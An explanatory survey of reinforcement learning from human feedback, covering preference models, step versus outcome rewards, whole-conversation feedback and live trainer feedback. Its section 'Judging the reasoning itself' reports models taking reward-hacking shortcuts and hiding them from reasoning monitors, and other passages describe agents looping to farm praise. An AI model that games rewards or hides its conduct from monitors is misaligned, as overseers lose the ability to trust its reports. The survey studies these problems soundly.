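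The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without having to write a reward function for it. They estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

Christiano and colleagues also used simulated answers to test whether the reward model learned more from comparisons or from scores. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, but neither form was consistently better in the Atari games.

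According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues extended this design in 2018 by having human players demonstrate the task first, then counting each demonstration as better than anything the agent did. Researchers working on language models replaced the clip with a complete answer and usually gave it one score.

The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The demonstrations for fine-tuning GPT-3 covered about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

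A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When the engineers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in many pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model had six billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training was unstable with larger reward models. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't fix a zero point for the scores, so the engineers shifted them to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

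People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Its scores fell on some standard language tests, and the engineers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

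The reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

Developers have since changed each part of this recipe. DPO can replace both the reward model and PPO. Where answers are either right or wrong, much of the training now uses verifiable rewards. Software can also produce some comparisons without a person. To teach a model to follow the instruction "respond in all lowercase", the software generates one answer with that instruction and one without, checks for capitals, and records the answer that complies as the preferred one. Lambert reports that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs chosen for general quality. Most developers still reduce judgements to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

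### Do people add up the rewards?

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person watching two clips prefers the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare something else: how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. They call this shortfall *regret*. When chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

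V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state if the agent does everything right from there on.

The coffee robot example shows how the two models differ. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a full cup at the sink, loses 1 point for each second of walking, and always walks slowly. Two one-second clips begin halfway along the four-second route, and the robot walks towards the sink in one and away from it in the other. Each clip has a total reward of −1, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The regret model also considers what the robot can still earn after the clip. The best possible return from the halfway point is 8. After walking towards the sink, the robot can still earn 9, so the regret is 8 − (−1 + 9) = 0. After walking away, it can earn only 7, so the regret is 8 − (−1 + 7) = 2. The regret model therefore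 predicts that 88% of people will choose the clip in which the robot walks towards the sink.

The two models also differ in how they account for luck. A fast walk that happens to end without a spill earns 8 points, more than the 6 for a slow walk, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer it. Under the regret model, it is a bad decision that turned out well, since fast walks earn only 3 on average. Knox and colleagues think people can judge in either way, depending on how an experimenter asks the question.

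To test the idea, researchers recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a small amount. Participants learned these values and practised driving before they compared clips. After removing people who did not seem to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

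They measured each model by its average loss on choices held back from fitting. Guessing scores 0.69, the total-reward model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. The total-reward model typically gave about 54% probability to what the person chose, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model describes people's choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. It also needed fewer choices to learn rewards that produced good driving, though both models did well with enough data.

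The study used one simple game, and the participants had been taught what everything was worth. The van's moves always had the same effect, so it didn't test how people treat luck. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

If Knox and colleagues are right, the scores learned by the standard procedure would approximate the *optimal advantage* rather than a reward, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, so it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent could then take the highest-scoring action each time, with no further reinforcement learning.

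Treating these scores as rewards does surprisingly little harm. If the scores are exact, the best policy stays the same, and the agent learns faster because each score already reflects future outcomes. This may explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly.

Small errors cause trouble because comparisons don't fix the scores' zero point. If the best action at each step scores slightly above zero, an agent that adds up its scores can score higher by going in circles than by finishing. If it scores slightly below, the agent may rush to end the task. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better method was the one expected from the bias towards circling or stopping. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making every task run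 for a fixed time.

The two models predict the same choices between two complete answers to a single question, because both answers start from the same prompt and finish the task. In a conversation, their predictions can differ. InstructGPT's training treats each reply as a separate task, which makes little sense if the score is a reward, since a good reply may bring benefits several turns later, but is reasonable if people have already taken those later turns into account when judging the reply. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the difference would matter to engineers who wanted to add up scores over a whole conversation, since a small error in the score's zero point could then train a chatbot to prolong conversations or cut them short.

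Researchers can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the interface where they compare clips so that their choices fit whichever preference model the software uses.

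## Choosing how much behaviour each judgement covers

A person can judge one word of an answer, a phrase, a step of reasoning, the whole answer, or a conversation containing many answers. Researchers call the amount of behaviour that one judgement covers its *granularity*. Judging small units shows the learner where a fault lies, but it takes more labels, and some faults are visible only in larger units. When a judgement covers a large unit, the training procedure has to work out which part led to it. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which also arises when a trainer presses a feedback button a second too late.

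### One wrong step in ten

Suppose a model solves a maths problem in ten steps of about 20 tokens each. Steps one to six are right. In step seven the model divides 84 by 6 and writes 12 instead of 14. In the last three steps it does correct arithmetic on the wrong number, so the final answer is wrong.

| Unit judged | What the learner can find out | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The "12" in step seven is wrong | About 200 |
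| Phrase | "84 ÷ 6 = 12" is wrong | About 30, at three phrases a step |
| Step | Steps one to six are right and step seven is wrong | 7, stopping at the first mistake |
| Whole answer | There is a mistake somewhere | 1 |
| Conversation | A tutoring session that included this solution went badly | 1 for all the replies in the session |

These counts exaggerate the difference in human effort. If the first error is in step seven, a person can mark it with one click, and software can then label the six earlier steps as correct. Without an answer key, a person judging the whole answer also has to read as far as step seven to find the error, which takes about as long. Whole-answer labels save a lot of human time only when software can check the final answer, because then they require none.

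People rarely label single tokens, most of which are neither right nor wrong by themselves. Token-level signals usually come from software, which can, for example, derive them from a user's next message.

The unit also affects what training does to the six good steps. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

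advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The ten-step solution is wrong, so every token in it gets −0.58, including those in the six correct steps. Over many groups, sound steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out, but this takes many attempts. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Step labels would still have given the ten-step solution credit for its first six steps.

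### Marking the answer or marking the steps

*Outcome supervision* bases the training signal only on the final result, while *process supervision* bases it on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school maths problems. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, mistakes in the reasoning behind right ones. In one solution, the model reached the correct number of face masks after claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

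The kind of supervision made little difference to how often final answers were correct. A model that imitated full worked solutions got 22.3% of answers wrong, and a model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% wrong. The kind of supervision had a larger effect on the reasoning. Among correct answers, the best model trained purely on outcomes had faulty reasoning 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on worked solutions and then on human labels on individual steps.

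The human step labels don't explain that improvement. Another model started from the same worked solutions but was trained against a reward model that had learned only from whether final answers were right. The resulting model's reasoning was faulty 3.4% of the time. The outcome-trained reward model matched human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad reasoning can more easily lead to a well-rated result. The reasoning figures are noisy. The 3.8% would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 7.1% if one was enough.

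*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

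A *process reward model* (PRM) trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten sound steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If step seven, which contains the division error, gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.06. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions, since twenty sound steps at 0.95 each would give 0.36.

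The researchers tested the PRM by having it choose one of many model-written solutions to each problem. Its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with smaller models. They trained the reward models on the same solutions and used the large PRM as the labeller in place of people. Step labels produced better reward models at every quantity of data. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment, because most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere and learning that another one failed adds little. They also think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues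 found no such advantage in final answers, since a few step labels and many outcome labels give similar results.

However, Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against the PRM. Picking the best of a set of finished solutions is a less demanding test than reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Fitting the unit to the fault

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on rewards for small units of ordinary prose, which doesn't divide neatly into steps. They asked workers to mark the faults in short answers to factual questions. Two workers marking the same answer rarely agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a false claim.

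The researchers therefore chose a different unit for each kind of fault. They used part of a sentence for irrelevance and repetition, a sentence for false or unsupported claims, and the whole answer for missing information, because missing information has no location in the text. Each kind of fault had its own reward model, and the policy received each reward at the end of the unit it covered. For example, the policy lost 0.5 points for a false sentence as soon as the sentence ended.

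Marking faults took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers. Writing a model answer took about 15 minutes. Training on the marked faults produced fewer faults of every kind than training on the workers' comparisons. Workers also judged overall quality on 200 questions. They preferred the model trained on marked faults 30.5% of the time and the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, and the rest were ties.

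Separate rewards can also conflict. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages and its answers became about three quarters longer. By adjusting the weight of each reward, the researchers could choose between short, relevant answers and longer, more complete ones.

A second experiment varied only how much text each reward covered. An existing toxicity scorer rated the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so the only extra information was where the toxicity lay. The toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, and to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text. The experiment shows that locating a fault speeds up learning, but not how people would have judged the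 text, because the same scorer supplied both the rewards and the results.

### Step rewards after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, the engineers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, they found it hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, they expected the policy to exploit errors in a learned reward model, which they would then have to keep retraining.

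Scale was a serious obstacle to having people judge each step of a model's reasoning. PRM800K, a dataset of such judgements, covers 75,000 solutions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, made about 5.3 million attempts during training (10,400 updates with 512 attempts in each). DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers and a required format, both of which software could check. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

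But ignoring the steps left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the engineers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, even though this slightly lowered performance. The paper reports that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and it doesn't rule them out for training.

Since then, researchers have worked on all three problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one way to label steps without people, in which a model continues the solution several times from each step and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step six and only one of eight after step seven, the steps get 0.75 and 0.125. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. The label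 also measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. If step seven wrongly states that 84 ÷ 6 is 12, a capable model might notice the error and recover, and the step would get a good label. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation, comparing each step with a reference solution, but this can mark down a valid alternative route.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check reasoning steps without using step labels. The model reads a solution, gives a verdict on each step, then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for that prediction. If checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, training should improve its checking too. A four-billion-parameter model trained on 3,200 solutions did well on ProcessBench,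 a test of finding mistakes in reasoning. This doesn't establish that a policy trained on the verdicts would reason better.

Steps remain hard to judge in some kinds of work. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a project on generating software tests, people checked 450 step labels and corrected 46. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search for documents before answering a question. It measures agreement between labellers with kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added useful information. This supports DeepSeek's second objection, although reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample.

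To limit exploitation, some researchers make step rewards depend on the outcome. One method for code adds a reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. Another, called PRIME, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest attempts. *VeriGate* (2026) takes it as given that step rewards are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of an automatic check.

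When a problem has a checkable answer, the outcome is the safer main reward, and step signals are a supplement to use only if they improve training enough to be worth the extra computation. When no reliable check exists, the case for judging steps is stronger, provided that people can recognise a good step.

### Judging a whole conversation

A user might ask a chatbot for a condolence letter without saying how well they knew the person who died. The chatbot can write the letter immediately or ask first. A rater who sees only the next reply will probably prefer the letter, because a question doesn't give the user what they asked for.

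Looking further ahead can reverse that choice. Suppose a letter that suits the user is worth 10 points and one that needs rewriting is worth 4. Without asking, the chatbot guesses the relationship correctly 40% of the time, so writing immediately is worth 6.4 on average. After asking, it gets the letter right 90% of the time. Subtracting 1 point for the delay makes asking worth 8.4 on average. A rater could in principle allow for this, but would have to guess how the user will reply and what the chatbot will do with the information.

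In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue for comparing finished conversations rather than single replies. They trained a model to teach topics such as the periodic table to a simulated student, who might learn best from discussion, lectures or practical work. Google's Gemini Ultra model supplied the preferences in place of people.

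Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) generates two conversations from the same starting point and estimates which one the judge would prefer. A reply has a high value if it raises the chance that the finished conversation will be preferred to one produced by the current policy. The algorithm doesn't need to give each conversation a score, so it can represent circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model can't. After each turn, a second network estimates how well the conversation is going, which helps assign credit to individual replies.

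With 770-million-parameter models, Gemini preferred lessons from the better version of MTPO to lessons from a model trained on comparisons of single replies 72.3% of the time. The comparison was fair because the judge of single replies was instructed to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Judging whole conversations instead of single replies accounts for only part of the gain. Ordinary RLHF with comparisons of whole conversations beat the single-reply model just 54.8% of the time, though it won 82% of the time with three-billion-parameter models.

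Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep the single reply as the unit but reward it for what happens next. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these longer conversations:

score = task success − penalty for length + engagement

The penalty grows with the number of tokens the user reads and writes, up to 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply gave code that also deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher when the scoring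 looked two or three turns ahead.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way and had 201 people write documents with either the trained model or one of two untrained versions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the ordinary untrained one, and people spent 10.4% less time. In simulated tasks, the gains in accuracy were small in absolute terms. For example, accuracy on hard maths problems was 12.5% with a model prompted to ask questions and 16.5% with the best trained model.

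The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but the share of clear questions it failed to answer directly rose from 10% to 28%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given. A simulated user who answers patiently can make questions seem less of a burden than they are.

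### Judging the reasoning itself

Step labels are often presented as a safety measure. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of assuming that a good outcome indicates good behaviour. But people also use a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and training on that reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence.

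Google looked for reward hacking, or shortcuts, in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

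If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

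Some step labels avoid this danger. In PRM800K, the written steps were the work itself, so a labeller who marked 84 ÷ 6 = 12 as wrong was correcting arithmetic. In Google's run, training put pressure on the model's account of its own conduct, and the model could respond by leaving things out. When a model reasons at length before answering, the same label can both correct the work and put pressure on the model's account of it, since written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the answer, as Uesato and colleagues caution.

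When DeepSeek trained R1, it based the helpfulness reward on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it based the harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

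## Giving feedback while the agent acts

In live training, a person watches an agent and responds while it acts, by pressing a key for "good" or "bad", moving a pointer along a scale or taking over the controls. The agent's behaviour can change within seconds, so the trainer can see the effect of one response before giving the next. Nobody has to write a reward function or prepare clips for comparison. But trainers respond late and often stop giving feedback after a while, and the same response may mean something different in the tenth minute than in the first.

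### Learning what the trainer will approve of

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, treats each press as a verdict on what the agent has just done. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built it around a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. The software repeats the same loop at every time step:

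1. It adds up the feedback since the previous step, h.
2. If h is not zero, it calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to reduce it.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action now available, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

If nobody has pressed anything, the model stays as it is, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training altogether.

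Suppose the model predicts feedback of +0.2 for walking fast with the coffee and +0.1 for walking slowly. The robot walks fast, and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the error is −1.2. If each update corrects a quarter of the error, the prediction for walking fast falls to −0.1. That is below the prediction for walking slowly, so the robot walks slowly next time. The trainer's disapproval has made the robot try something new without random experimenting. This stops working if there is a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

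A TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, not what may follow. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, a person who presses "bad" when the robot speeds up is anticipating a spill. Relying on the trainer's foresight replaces most of the credit assignment problem with ordinary prediction from labelled examples. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly.

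Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average, far more than any earlier learning program had managed so soon. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, 19 people trained agents that beat a standard algorithm for the first five attempts. After that, a version of the algorithm tuned for longer training caught up. The trainers had practised beforehand, and at least a quarter of them couldn't program.

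Knox and Stone used a simple linear model over hand-picked features. Deep TAMER, from 2018, replaced it with a neural network, so agents could learn from images.

### Why praise makes a poor reward

A more obvious approach would treat each press as points and let an ordinary algorithm maximise the total. Suppose a trainer gives the coffee robot +1 for each step towards the sink, but −1 for only every second step away. A robot that takes two steps forward and two steps back collects 2 − 1 = +1 and can do it again. Delivering the coffee earns +5 but ends the trip, so the robot can earn no more points. The robot that maximises its total will pace back and forth forever. A TAMER robot predicts more praise for a step forward than for a step back, so it walks to the sink.

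Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops *positive circuits*. They arise easily because trainers tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In records from 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 did so, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

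The researchers then had people train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and varied the discount factor. At 0 the agent behaves like TAMER, and at 1 it values distant praise as much as immediate praise. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the water. In 35 of the 42 reward models learned from these trainers, the robot could have earned endless praise by going round some loop. Mild discounting doesn't remove the problem, because at a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which can easily exceed the praise for finishing.

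One remedy is to send the robot straight back to the start each time it finds the water, so that reaching the goal no longer ends the praise. With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did about as well as those with 0, and they also learned more about the task. When the usual route was blocked after training, 9 of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water. None of those with a discount factor below 0.9 did. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns where it is supposed to end up, so its trainer has to teach it what to do everywhere.

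The remedy relied on the software recalculating the value of every square about 40 times per move, which is practical only in a tiny maze. When the calculation was limited mostly to squares near the robot, as larger tasks require, far fewer robots succeeded. The researchers therefore recommend learning without look-ahead for current applications, and further research on look-ahead.

### Matching a late press to the right action

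People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. An agent that acts once every few seconds is still on the same action when the feedback arrives, but a robot that makes five decisions a second has already started another. TAMER therefore divides each piece of feedback among recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the delay, and each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

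Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The step in progress when the press arrives gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The three steps before it each cover a third of the possible delays, so each gets a third of the credit. A single +1 therefore adds 0.33 to each of the three. If the trainer presses again 0.2 seconds later, the window has moved on by one step:

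| Step, in seconds before the first press | Credit from first press | Credit from second press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 to 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The later version of TAMER trains its model using these totals as labels. Some credit always goes to the wrong steps, but if the robot makes the same good move many times, different moves surround it each time, so the misplaced credit is spread among them.

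The right time window for matching feedback to actions depends on the task. Knox and Stone assumed delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in Mountain Car, and Deep TAMER spread credit over steps from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the person gave feedback. People take longer to judge whether a searching robot is heading somewhere sensible than to react by reflex, which takes a fraction of a second.

### Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

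TAMER's model assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated every move on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

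The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed examples. In the first two walks the dog behaved as described: a bad dog cut through the green squares, an alright dog took an unnecessarily long detour, and a good dog took the best route. In the third walk every dog took the detour. The first move of that walk was identical for everyone, but the ratings were not:

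| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same move | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People approved of the detour when it was an improvement and disapproved when it wasn't. Ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures an action against the agent's current behaviour. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can stand still, which is worth 0, walk fast, which is worth 3, or walk slowly, which is worth 6. If the robot nearly always stands still, walking fast has an advantage of about +3. Once it nearly always walks slowly, walking fast has an advantage of about −3. A trainer who praises the fast walk early in training and scolds it later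 is therefore consistent by this measure. Praise for the slow walk should also fade as its advantage shrinks.

Advantage only partly matches people's ratings in the dog experiment. An "alright" dog that takes its usual detour is doing as well as before, so its advantage is about zero, yet people rated it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog against both its past behavior and the route they wanted.

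COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) therefore needs no model of the trainer. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's weights by

α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. Positive feedback moves the weights in this direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. Dividing by the probability compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

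COACH handles delayed feedback by shifting it back a fixed number of steps and then letting it affect earlier steps with decreasing strength. MacGlashan and colleagues tried it on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The effect of an ordinary +1 or −1 halved for about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. A special +4 faded so slowly that it covered almost the whole training session, and the trainer used it to reward a long sequence of actions at once.

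### When each reading holds

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. The result still holds if the trainer adds a constant to all the scores in a given situation, so trainers can be generous as long as they don't favour particular actions. But to judge the advantage, the trainer has to know how the agent currently behaves, and people can only estimate that from the actions they have seen.

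The proof doesn't cover a trainer who marks every action against a fixed standard, which is the case TAMER was designed for. If TAMER's predictions rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, the agent behaves as the trainer wants. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improved, and chose a model that keeps adjusting to new feedback. Such a model helps with slow changes, but it can't update predictions for actions the agent has stopped taking.

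The robot experiment shows how this can go wrong. The trainer wanted the robot to stay put whenever it saw a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay for the ball with many quick button presses, then trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove off. Suppose TAMER had predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single +1 is less than 5, so TAMER would have lowered its prediction for staying until it fell below the prediction for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

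COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of TAMER's two failures involved *lure training*, an animal-training technique in which the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, led it to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole trip. However, the trainer was a co-author who used the techniques COACH is designed to exploit, so the result shows what COACH allows but is a poor guide to which method suits ordinary people. TAMER better suits a trainer who applies a clear standard throughout, while COACH suits one who praises progress and stops giving feedback once a lesson is learned, which is closer to how the dog trainers behaved.

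### Continuous scores in harder tasks

Early live-training experiments mostly used simple games and few trainers. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) recruited 50 people with no experience of the tasks or algorithms. They gave feedback by moving a mouse pointer over a scale instead of clicking, so every moment received a score. The tasks were bowling, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent in hide-and-seek, and the agents saw only images.

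GUIDE shifts all scores back in time by a fixed delay, 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the other games. The researchers chose these delays by testing the system on themselves. GUIDE then adds each score to the game's own reward and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the sum, while a second network learns to predict the person's scores. After ten minutes the person stops scoring, and the second network supplies the scores for another ten minutes.

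In the maze and hide-and-seek, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had adapted to these tasks. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as mentally rotating shapes trained better agents than the group as a whole.

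GUIDE treats praise as ordinary reward with a discount factor of 0.99, the same combination that led Knox and Stone's robots to avoid the goal. The games' scoring may have prevented that problem. Human scores ranged from −1 to 1, while the maze and hide-and-seek deducted 1 point per step and gave 10 for success. Even constant full praise would only cancel the deduction, so an agent could never gain by going in circles. Without a time penalty, the same method would not have this protection.

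### Turning live scores into comparisons

GUIDE's second network learns from scores whose meaning changes over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found near-identical moments in GUIDE's recordings that the same person had scored very differently minutes apart. They suggest that people reward exploration early on but later expect the agent to head for the target.

Suppose a person scores exploring 0.6 and dithering 0.1 in the first minute, then scores them −0.1 and −0.6 in the eighth. The person preferred exploring both times, but a network trained on the raw scores learns to rate early dithering above late exploring. *Pref-GUIDE* therefore compares only scores given within the same five seconds. Each window contains ten short clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score in a pair counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case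 the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from the pairs using the standard Bradley-Terry method, and replaces GUIDE's second network once the person has left.

Using GUIDE's existing recordings, Ji and Chen found that comparing feedback scores given within five seconds of each other worked better than GUIDE in all three games for the 15 people with the highest test scores. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the maze. This method corrects for a person's standard drifting over minutes, but it can't help much if the person wasn't paying attention.

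A second version trains a separate reward model for each person, has all 50 models vote on every pair, and uses the share of votes as the label. It did best in every game, and in the maze and hide-and-seek it even beat an expert-designed reward. Pooling everyone's data into one reward model worked less well in those two games, so the voting itself helped. But the voting version uses feedback from 50 people to train each agent, which adds up to more than eight hours of human time for the maze alone, while GUIDE uses ten minutes of feedback from one person.

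### Taking over too late

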